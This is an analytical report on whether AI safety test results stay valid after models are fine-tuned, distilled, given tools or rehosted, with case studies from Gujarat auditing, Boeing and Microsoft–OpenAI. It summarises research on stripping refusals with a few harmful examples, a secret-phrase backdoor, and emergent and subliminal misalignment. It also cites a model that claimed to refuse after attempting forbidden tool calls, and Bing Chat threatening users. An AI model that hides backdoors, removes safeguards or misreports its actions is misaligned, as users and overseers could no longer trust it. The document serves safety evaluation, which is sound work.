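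Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee, and the auditor sent the results to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories. About half carried on as before. For the rest, they made several changes at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, so the factory could neither choose its auditor nor threaten to withhold payment. A separate team repeated some of the measurements to check whether the auditor had reported truthfully. In the second year, more accurate auditors also earned more.

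Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. Many reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

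The factories' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The reduction was modest, but the experiment had only made the reports more truthful, without changing the factories' equipment or the pollution limits.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Random assignment might achieve little without the repeat measurements, for example. The result also depended on a regulator that could punish polluters, since a factory has little reason to fear an accurate report if the regulator does not act on it.

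For AI companies, the experiment suggests that who owns the model may matter less than who employs the evaluator. An evaluator that needs repeat business from a model's developer has the same conflict of interest whether the developer sells the model to others or uses it in its own product. An integrator that brings its model in-house and keeps choosing its own evaluators leaves them with the conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had, even if they are more honest than those auditors were.

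### Boeing's missing bolts

Boeing made the fuselages for its 737 airliners at its own plant in Wichita, Kansas, until it sold the plant in 2005. The plant became Spirit AeroSystems, and Boeing bought the fuselages from Spirit for the next two decades.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 at about 14,800 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an emergency exit. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries. Boeing had delivered the plane to the airline about three months earlier.

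The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that four bolts that should have held the door plug down were missing when Boeing delivered the plane (*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, 2025). The plug had moved upwards by fractions of an inch during earlier flights until it came free. Either of the two lower bolts alone would have prevented this.

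The bolts were in place when the fuselage left the supplier, Spirit, in Wichita. They were removed at Boeing's own factory in Renton, Washington, during the repair of rivets that one of Spirit's suppliers had installed badly.

| Date in 2023 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Spirit | Closes the plug in Wichita and records that the bolts are in place |
| 31 August | Spirit and Boeing | The fuselage arrives in Renton |
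| 1 September | Boeing | Finds five bad rivets beside the plug and asks Spirit to fix them |
| 6 September | Spirit's contractors | Sign off the rivets as replaced, but a Boeing inspector finds them "just painted over" |
| 8 September | Spirit | Declares the damage acceptable |
| 11 September | Boeing | Disagrees and insists on new rivets |
| 18 September | Boeing | Opens the plug, which means removing the bolts, so that Spirit can reach the rivets |
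| 19 September | Unknown | Somebody closes the plug without the bolts |
| 20 September | Boeing | An inspector approves the paperwork without looking at the plane |

Spirit later explained that the mechanic who signed for the rivets on 6 September had confused the plane with another one.

Boeing had a procedure to prevent this kind of mistake. Anyone who disturbed a part that had already passed inspection had to create a "removal record", which cancelled the earlier approval and listed the steps and inspections needed to restore the part. Whoever opened the door plug did not create one, so Boeing's system still listed the plug as closed and approved. The inspector on 20 September confirmed that every step of the rivet repair had a signature, but none of those steps involved the plug. By then, interior panels covered the place where the bolts should have been.

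On 17 September, Boeing's internal tracking system carried a reminder to staff that any removal needed a record first. Spirit's staff in Renton could not read that system. They also could not open the plug, because Boeing allowed only its own employees to disturb finished work. So Boeing had to open the plug, Spirit had to replace the rivets, and Boeing had to close the plug again.

Even an employee who wanted to follow the procedure would have found it hard. The instructions ran to more than 50 pages and contained more exceptions than rules. Boeing had revised them substantially 11 times in ten years, and between 2018 and 2023 they featured in 16 compliance problems involving the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses aircraft makers. The job was also rare. The factory was building about 30 planes a month, but in the roughly 20 months before this plane arrived, Boeing had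 recorded opening or removing plugs there on only six. Only one member of the 24-person door team usually did this work, and that employee was on leave on both 18 and 19 September.

Investigators found records of 62 plug openings or removals since 2018, each with the proper paperwork. The search could only find openings that someone had recorded, so it does not show that every opening was documented.

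The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and that weak FAA oversight contributed. Its statement of cause does not mention Spirit. In a separate statement, board member Michael Graham doubted that Boeing's systems would have caught this type of error even if staff had documented the removal properly.

This was mainly an in-house failure. Boeing's staff took the bolts out in its own factory without following its procedure, which had also caused trouble on production lines for other aircraft. Owning Spirit would not have shortened the instructions or trained the door team.

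The split between the companies still contributed to the accident. Seventeen days of messages and disagreement passed between the discovery of the rivets and the opening of the plug. Meanwhile, the plane moved from the first few of the factory's ten positions to the last. If one company had employed everyone, a single crew might have opened the plug, replaced the rivets and closed it again in the first week. This is a guess, because the accident report does not examine that possibility.

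The companies' documents did not fully match either. Spirit had designed the plug, and its drawing called for operating the finished plug to check that it moved smoothly. None of Boeing's work instructions for the 737 included this check. When Boeing noticed the gap after the accident, it found that nobody could do the check once the plug was fully installed. The gap was unrelated to the missing bolts, but it shows how a safety test that one company specifies may never be done in the other's factory.

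### Buying the factory back

Boeing tightened its control over Spirit before it owned the company. After the accident, it added inspections in Wichita, began requiring approval of each fuselage before shipment, and reviewed Spirit's processes jointly with Spirit. A big enough customer can demand a lot through a contract, especially when a regulator is demanding the same things of the customer.

Boeing completed its purchase of Spirit AeroSystems on 8 December 2025 and presented the deal as a commitment to safety and quality (Boeing, 2025). About 15,000 workers at five sites began moving to Boeing. Aviation News Online's *Boeing completes acquisition of Spirit AeroSystems* gives the price as $4.7 billion.

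A year later, the results are mixed. 中财网's *波音737生产延迟威胁盈利 质量管控成最大瓶颈* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on 737 delays, describes quality problems in Wichita that Boeing has struggled to eliminate. The factories around Seattle, including Renton, now refuse to accept defective fuselages. That has cut repair work there by about 40%, but it has also slowed work in Wichita and held back 737 production. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, told investors that the Wichita plant had to put the full quality programme in place first, and Boeing has postponed its production targets.

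The 40% drop is the most encouraging figure in the case, since fewer repairs in Renton mean fewer occasions to open something and forget to close it properly. But it is hard to credit the drop to ownership. Any customer can refuse bad fuselages, and Boeing had started to demand approval before shipment while Spirit was still independent. Ownership may have made the policy easier to sustain, because when Boeing refuses a fuselage it now also bears the cost of the delay in Wichita and can decide to accept that cost. One year is too short to tell, particularly if Novak and Stern's pattern applies and the benefits of integration arrive late.

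### What carries over to AI models

An integrator choosing a model is in a similar position to a factory buying fish. The integrator can measure speed and price immediately, but it cannot easily see how carefully the supplier tested for rare and dangerous behaviour. However, a test of a released model applies to every unmodified copy, whereas each new catch of fish would need its own test.

A supplier's safety results can go out of date when an integrator trains the model further, just as Spirit's record that the door plug's bolts were in place was accurate on 28 July but out of date by 19 September. Boeing's removal record was a sensible solution, despite the faults in its instructions, because it cancelled the old approval automatically. An AI company could similarly cancel the relevant test results after any further training, new tool or change of filter, until somebody repeated the tests.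 Staff could use the list of cancelled results to see which tests to run. The instructions would have to be much shorter than Boeing's 50 pages.

The comparison between aircraft and AI models is weaker for inspection. The day after the accident, the FAA grounded 171 737-9s with door plugs until their operators had inspected them. Operators had checked all but four by the end of the month, and every plug they inspected had its bolts. A mechanic could confirm this for each plane by looking in a few known places. No similar inspection can confirm that a model will refuse when it should, and refusal tests can only estimate how often its refusals fail.

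Aircraft makers also have detailed standards that can settle disputes. Spirit thought the damaged rivets were acceptable and Boeing did not. Boeing won because there were engineering requirements for rivets and because Boeing's quality system governed all work in its factory. There is no equivalent standard for jailbreaks. If 2% of jailbreak attempts on a model succeed, and its supplier considers this good while the integrator considers it dangerous, the outcome will probably depend on which company needs the other more.

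The biggest difference between aviation and AI is regulation. Boeing's FAA production certificate makes it responsible for ensuring that the finished plane matches its approved design, whoever made the parts. When FAA inspectors visited Spirit's factories, they were officially checking how well Boeing controlled its supplier. American AI companies do not need a comparable certificate to release a model.

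Even a regulator with these powers can miss a great deal. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors listed 68 possible violations at Renton, but none referred to the removal procedure, although inspectors knew about its history of problems. The agency also normally destroyed its enforcement records five years after closing a case, which made a ten-year pattern harder to see.

Investigators of AI failures may also lack the records they need to trace a fault, as the NTSB did. It had text messages, badge records, photographs and interviews, but still could not establish who opened or closed the door plug. Security camera footage might have shown them, but Boeing kept the recordings for only 30 days, and the plug came off more than three months after the repair. AI companies often have good reasons to delete their logs quickly, including their users' privacy. But if a fault takes months to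 cause harm, the logs that could show which company introduced it may already be gone.

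## Whether a model's safety results survive modification and integration

An integrator can train a model further, distil it, give it tools or move it to another host, and any of these changes can make the supplier's safety results outdated. Researchers have tested all four changes, but most experiments measured refusals, which are easy to damage and often easy to repair. Few measured dangerous capabilities before and after the change, so the effect on dangerous-capability results is partly guesswork.

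### Further training

Training a model on harmless examples can unintentionally weaken its refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained both models in a single pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Before and after the training, they sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst grade.

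| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The researchers used the officially recommended settings for Llama-2, so careless training doesn't explain the result, although more aggressive settings made it worse. Both models got worse most consistently in categories including malware and fraud, so an integrator that rechecks only a few other categories might miss the problem.

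Both models are long obsolete, but the problem persists in newer ones. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained three newer small models on Dolly. The share of harmful requests that Qwen-2.5-3B complied with rose from 18% to 32% on HarmBench, a standard test. Gemma-2-2B's share rose from 16% to 53% on SORRY-Bench, another standard test.

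The results depended heavily on the format of the training data. Chat models normally receive each message wrapped in markers that show who is speaking. When the researchers left these markers out of the training data, Qwen's rate stayed at 18% and Gemma's rose only to 29%. But both models then improved much less at following instructions, which is usually why a company trains a model.

Training a model on a narrow task can also make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect now called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misbehaviour as broad but uneven across questions. The researchers tried different training schedules and found none that clearly avoided it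 while teaching the narrow task equally well. However, the model's internal activity on a test question before the training could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. An integrator that holds the weights could use this to choose its tests. At a minimum, a company training a coding model, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 from an open-weight base, should test it on subjects other than code.

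These researchers trained the models themselves, whereas *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines modified models that other people had published on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. It covers popular versions of small Llama and Qwen models, adapted for purposes such as coding, tool use and cybersecurity. Some makers had deliberately removed the models' refusals, and the selection favoured well-documented models. The sample therefore can't show how often ordinary modification does damage, which an integrator would most like to know.

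Removing refusals on purpose is very cheap. Qi and colleagues made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most harmful requests by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that a supplier can detect this kind of training on its own servers and cut off the customer, but can do neither once the weights are public. The claim about detection was optimistic in 2023, because as far as Qi and colleagues could tell, their data did not trigger OpenAI's checks.

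Researchers trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave when a prompt contained a secret phrase. The model gave answers that received the worst safety grade to 4% of harmful requests without the phrase and 63% with it. An integrator that downloads a model modified by a stranger could therefore rerun all the standard tests and still miss deliberate tampering.

Accidental damage is easier to repair. Mixing 250 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 32% to 22%, though using 1,000 did no better and the original rate was 5.5%. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had more success with models trained to reason step by step. They steered each model towards refusing, had it write out its safety reasoning, filtered out bad answers and trained it on the rest. Because each model learned from its own writing, it kept most of its reasoning ability.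 The method made a small Qwen model safer than a standard reinforcement-learning method did, in about a seventh of the time. An integrator therefore has little excuse for leaving such damage unrepaired, but it has to test the model to find the damage.

### Distillation

A student model has no safety results of its own. It may inherit refusals from the network it started as, but distillation can weaken them, as other training does. Budathoki and colleagues distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 3-billion-parameter one using harmless instructions from the Dolly dataset. The student's compliance with harmful requests on HarmBench rose from 12% to 40% with the chat markers and to 30% without them.

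They mainly blame the student's format, but their results do not fully fit that explanation. In the Gemma experiment, the student's rate on SORRY-Bench rose to 51% when both teacher and student used the chat format. It stayed between 17% and 19% in every other combination, including when only the student used it.

Training a student model on a safe teacher model's outputs does not guarantee that the student will be safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports an attempt to make models harder to jailbreak by training them on safe answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. The students became less safe, although only 3.1% of the jailbreaks worked on o1-mini itself. One possible reason is that the training data included the refusals but not the reasoning that led to them. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty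 Remains* (2026), students did learn from their teachers' reasoning, but their safety still varied with the teacher, and larger or more capable teachers were not reliably better.

Distillation can even pass on traits that do not appear in the training data, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, even though it never saw the instruction and a company that screened its training data for mentions of cats would find none.

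In Cloud and colleagues' experiments with number lists, the trait passed from teacher to student when the two shared a base model, but mostly did not when their base models differed. They argue that when the teacher and student start with the same weights, training the student to imitate almost any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights toward the teacher's.

More recent experiments have weakened this condition but not overturned it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models and compared them with control students whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points among those students. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen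 their original training data in a different order, only 19% exceeded every control, with a typical increase of 0.8 points. When one model came from the Pythia family and the other from OLMo, 14% did, with a typical increase of 2.5 points.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen model that favored cats, a Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen families in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student's letter-counting score rose about 17 points after it trained on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions, while a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family did not improve.

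Hidden traits are therefore a smaller worry when the student model starts from a different base. A company that distils another company's closed model usually does, because it cannot download that model's base. A developer is more exposed if it trains a new version of its own model from the same base on the previous version's outputs, so building in-house may be worse than buying on this risk.

A student model may still acquire unwanted traits from a teacher built on a different base, for two reasons. First, ordinary text can carry far more information than lists of numbers, and Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through text that researchers had filtered. Commercial distillation, such as Apple's use of outputs from Google's Gemini, is likely to involve this richer kind of material. Second, a student on any base can learn faults that are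 visible in the teacher's outputs by training on them.

Even with a shared base, the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues saw transfer even when they trained all the weights. The effect also usually faded when the system prompt changed. In one case, a student chose the wolf 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 13% of the time without a system prompt. A different prompt might therefore protect a product's users, but a tester who doesn't use the product's prompt could miss the trait.

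### A new harness

An integrator who gives a model tools does not change its weights, but can still reduce how often it refuses harmful requests. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each request with tools that could carry it out. They kept the wording of the requests fixed and changed the set-up around them. Here are the refusal rates for three of the models, including those with the largest and smallest overall falls.

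| Set-up | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94% | 97% | 94% |
| System prompt for an agent, no tools | 96% | 97% | 94% |
| Tools available, instructions to reply in words | 55% | 81% | 87% |
| Tools available, instructions to act | 10% | 30% | 78% |

The agent's system prompt alone had little effect on refusals. The models refused less often once they could see the tools, and less often still when they were instructed to use them. They still recognised harm, since the researchers could read from their internal activity whether a request was harmful. But with tools available, a request had to register as considerably more harmful before the models refused.

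Seven of the eight models refused 89% to 100% of the requests in chat, but 10% to 79% when the instructions told them to act. A supplier's chat score would therefore barely help an integrator choose between them.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) found a similar gap with requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Qwen3-14B refused about 75 of every 100 harmful requests in chat, but with tools it made an unsafe call on about 39 of those 75. Wording may account for some of this, because the versions with tools also mentioned the tools by name. Command R 7B made unsafe calls on only 10% of the requests it had refused in chat, mainly because it rarely used tools. It made a call on 11% of all the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

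Commercial models can also look safer than they are when they avoid using tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models in February 2026, giving each access to simulated databases and business software. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of the runs that tried to provoke them, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Among runs in which a model used any tool, the rate was 11% to 24% across all six. Claude's apparent advantage would therefore mostly disappear in a product that depends on tools.

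Models sometimes said they would not do something they had already done. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a safe refusal, but in 211 of them it had also tried to make a forbidden call. A tester who read only the final messages would have passed all 266. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models, but it still makes sense to check their successors' actions as well as their words.

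The integrator can repair a lot of this itself, because it writes the system prompt. When Cartagena and Teixeira added a few sentences telling the model to check that each action was authorised, GPT-5.2's rate of avoiding forbidden calls rose from 31% to 73% and Claude's from 80% to 95%. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, safety instructions cut the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found that, for models that handle images, repeating the user's original request just before the final answer restored some of the lost refusals. A harness can also block forbidden calls. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, this reduced how often private data reached the user, but didn't measurably reduce how often models attempted forbidden calls.

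The roughly 17,500 runs cost about $120 in API fees, so even our small company could afford similar tests. We would probably spend more on the staff time needed to decide which actions are forbidden and write reliable checks for them. The supplier can't do much of that work, because whether an action such as deleting a record is allowed depends on the customer and the job.

### Hosting

An integrator that uses an open-weight model can often choose among many hosts. In late 2025, 23 of the 29 hosts listed on one Chinese marketplace offered DeepSeek-V3.1, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper by employees of the company behind the marketplace. These hosts do not all provide the same service, even if they start from the same weights.

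Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, began testing other hosts of Kimi K2 after users complained about how the model used tools. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. One measure is how many tool calls have the structure the tool requires. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025.

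| Host | K2 Thinking | K2 0905 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 87% | 100% |
| Together | 85% | 72% |

DeepInfra matched Moonshot on one version of the model but not the other, so a good result for a host may not apply to the next model it serves. The causes of these mismatches are mostly mundane. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces many odd benchmark scores to wrong text-generation settings. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a report from vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, advises users to get versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, the files that add the markers around each message. Moonshot competes with these hosts and benefits if they look unreliable, but it has published its code and half of the test requests so that others can check its results.

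These tests measure accuracy rather than safety, and a badly formed tool call will usually just fail. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) provide some evidence on safety in *The Silent Hyperparameter*. They kept the weights and hardware the same and changed only the software that runs the model, which changed a small DeepSeek model's vulnerability to jailbreaks by 8.9 percentage points.

Compression can do far more damage. Hosts often save memory through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six small models. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by more than ten percentage points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its main quality score rose by 8. Seven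 of the 11 versions made with two popular 4-bit methods had this problem. Formats that kept roughly five or more bits per weight changed refusal rates by less than three points.

Other results on compression are mixed or more reassuring. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) tested three small models on harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. After compression, one model refused more of them and two refused fewer. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) found that compressing Llama-3.1-8B changed internal signals related to safety by at most 4.4%. This is weak evidence about what users would see, because Kadadekar found that a similar signal barely changed even in versions that had lost most of their refusals. All these models are small, and the largest hosted models may withstand compression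 better.

Changing where a model is hosted can also remove protections that ran outside the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect safety scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), but only because filters on their makers' servers blocked every attack before it reached the model, so the scores don't show whether either model would have refused. *RefusalBench* (2026) similarly attributes Anthropic's unusually high refusal rate on biology questions to how users access the models rather than to the models' weights. An integrator that gets a model through a cloud company or reseller needs to ask whether the filters are included.

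It may also need to check that it is getting the right model. Hosts can save money by quietly serving a smaller or more compressed version, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out. This is the cost-cutting incentive that Hart and colleagues described. *KBF* (2026) checked 42 offers of named models on 11 platforms that resell access and found 12 that did not behave like the model advertised, ten of which were supposed to be Claude models. *DiFR* (2025) also found large differences among five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, but noted that harmless choices, such as a different chat template, could be responsible, so such differences do not prove cheating.

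Moonshot now gives hosts early access to new models so they can check their systems before release, and it plans to maintain a public ranking of their results. The full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. A supplier that already does this could add refusal tests for little extra money, and integrators could then compare hosts on safety as well as accuracy.

### Which tests to rerun

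The table below applies the idea of Boeing's removal record to a supplier's safety tests. Its entries are judgements based on these experiments. They are strict about refusals because refusals survived in some models and collapsed in others, with no reliable way to predict which.

It is more lenient about dangerous capabilities. Training a model to write better code is unlikely to teach it much about biological weapons, and a supplier that has tested versions of its model that it deliberately made dangerous, as OpenAI did, has already examined a worse case. Distillation and new tools deserve more caution, because distillation can give a student model abilities it lacked and tools can let a model do what it could previously only describe.

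| Change | Supplier tests that can be reused | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Dangerous capabilities, if the supplier also tested deliberately modified versions and the new training is on an unrelated subject | Refusals and jailbreaks in every category, and behaviour on subjects outside the new training |
| Distillation from a teacher with the same base | None in full; the base model's results show only where the student started | All tests, plus checks for the teacher's known faults using the product's own system prompt |
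| Distillation from a teacher with a different base | None in full, as above | All tests, with less effort spent on hidden traits |
| New harness | Tests of what the model knows, and chat refusals for any part of the product that is only chat | Refusals with the tools attached, checking actions as well as words, and any dangerous capability the tools could increase |
| New host, uncompressed model | Dangerous capabilities, after confirming that the host serves the right model | A sample of refusal and tool-use tests, or the full set if the supplier's scores depended on its own filters |
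| New host, compressed model | Dangerous capabilities, as a likely upper limit | All refusal and jailbreak tests, and a sample of tool-use tests |

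## Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models

Microsoft and OpenAI have worked together since 2019, and few integrators have been so close to their supplier. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, run its models on Azure (Microsoft's cloud service), sold other companies access to them, and built them into Bing, Office and Windows. Williamson would expect a long-term partnership between two companies this dependent on each other. They also had a joint body to review models before release, so if a close partnership is enough to get a whole product tested, Microsoft's products should have been tested that way.

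### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Before its 2023 AI Safety Summit, the British government asked AI companies to describe their safety policies. Microsoft (2023) replied that it ran a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. The companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any law or public commitment required them to. They had also agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably included adding it to a Microsoft product.

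The review included assessing the model's capabilities. Staff documented in detail how the two companies had identified, measured and reduced the risks, with adversarial testing and outside evaluations where they thought these appropriate. Microsoft then ran a second review on its own of the model inside the product, where it could add safeguards and check whether they worked.

In principle, this fills most of the gaps in the coding-assistant example, because both companies examine the model and the integrator tests the finished product. Microsoft's example was Bing Chat, the search chatbot it launched in February 2023. Microsoft red-teamed the model with OpenAI, then ran many rounds of red-teaming on the application, some with people who used it normally instead of attacking it. It also updated its measurements each time the product changed.

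Microsoft did not say who sat on the board, what the thresholds were, or what would happen if one company went ahead without approval.

### GPT-4 in India

In 2022, months before OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public, Microsoft tested it on Bing users in India without telling them.

Most of what is publicly known about the test comes from a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in April 2026 and based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) shows that the investigation was mainly about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and that the Indian test was a small part of it. According to the summary in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), OpenAI advised against the test and Microsoft proceeded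 without the joint board's clearance. Tasha McCauley, then a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

The two companies' accounts now agree on little except that the test happened. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first told the *New York Times* that the test had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that it had.

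It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam Online reports that OpenAI advised against it, but also that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff, or if OpenAI objected to a plan and did not learn that Microsoft had carried it out. It is also unclear whether the rules required a review, because a limited test might not have counted as "deployment". The wording suggests that it did, but the companies have never published the thresholds.

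The subject came up again in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. Musk accused the defendants of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified for Musk that the company had become more interested in products than in research. But she had also signed a letter calling for Altman's return after the directors fired him in 2023, because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise move to Microsoft, which she thought would be even less devoted to safety. She thought the model in the Indian test posed little risk.

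The jury also watched parts of a video deposition by McCauley, who said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider article reposted by Sarkari Forms, she said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from a safety review before its launch in India. This seems to merge two episodes, since GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023, about a year after the Bing test. Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site that covered the same day in court, describes the dispute over Turbo without mentioning India.

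McCauley had voted to fire Altman, so she was not a neutral witness. David Schizer, a law professor paid by Musk's side, said it would be "a big problem" if a chief executive withheld such information from the board, but he was relying on facts he had been asked to assume. The court dismissed the suit because it was filed too late, so it never decided what had happened.

In its 2023 account, Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the joint review. That can be true if the review came after the Indian test, but most readers would have assumed it came before any member of the public used the model.

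Microsoft has a partial defence, because releasing a product to a few people first is a standard precaution and real users find problems that red-teamers miss. But somebody still has to decide that the model is safe enough for those few people, and in India Microsoft seems to have made that decision alone.

### Bing Chat

The companies disagreed again over the launch of Bing Chat. In June 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing it too soon, but that Microsoft had done so anyway. Business Standard (2023) gives a likely reason for the hurry. Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched in November 2022, would draw attention away from the new Bing. Others thought Bing could benefit from seeing how the public used ChatGPT.

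Within days of the launch, Bing Chat was threatening some users and arguing with others about what year it was. The worst behaviour came in long conversations, so Microsoft limited the number of exchanges in each session.

Microsoft had red-teamed both the model and the product, so a missing round of tests does not explain the failure. Either the testers held too few long conversations to find the problem, or they found it and Microsoft launched anyway. Microsoft fixed it by changing the harness, which it could do without modifying OpenAI's model.

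Microsoft was a close partner of OpenAI, but only a few of its teams had access to the model's code and weights, according to Lokmat Times, which cites the *Journal*. The people building Bing or Office features may have known little more about GPT-4 than an ordinary licensee would.

### Why the board did not stop Microsoft

If OpenAI advised against the Indian test, someone there knew enough to object, so lack of information is a poor explanation for the test. The nonprofit's directors were the ones who weren't informed. They had no product to launch and could fire the chief executive, so they were well placed to insist on the review, but McCauley, one of them, learned of the test only because someone happened to tell her.

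Both companies had weak incentives to delay a release. Microsoft wanted to launch quickly, OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers, and each would have borne only part of the harm from a bad release. Review boards exist because people who want to launch have little incentive to wait, so a board that works only when both companies already want to wait does not add much.

I would put most of the blame on lack of authority.

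Microsoft had both the model and the search engine, and could connect them without OpenAI's help. As Hart and colleagues would put it, whoever controls the asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. OpenAI could object, but no published rule allowed it to withdraw the model or penalised Microsoft for ignoring the objection. But the contract is private and may have given OpenAI powers that it chose not to use. In that case, incentives would be a better explanation than control.

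The board's effect is harder to judge in cases where the companies did follow its process. It reviewed several models and required a written record of their risks and tests, but there is no public example of a model that it delayed or changed. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo is a small sign that the board had some influence. If Altman did claim that lawyers had exempted the model, he must have thought that skipping the review needed an excuse.

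Microsoft has held back a supplier's model when it controlled the release. In July 2025 its security teams red-teamed xAI's Grok 4 before offering it on Azure, and reportedly found serious problems. Microsoft usually offered OpenAI's models soon after their launch, but according to TechStory, Grok 4 had no confirmed release date on Azure. The delay was unusually easy to justify, because the Grok chatbot had just publicly praised Hitler and Microsoft did not depend on xAI as it did on OpenAI. Still, the case suggests that an integrator's tests can delay a release if the integrator controls the release and does not need the model right away.

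### Copilot Designer

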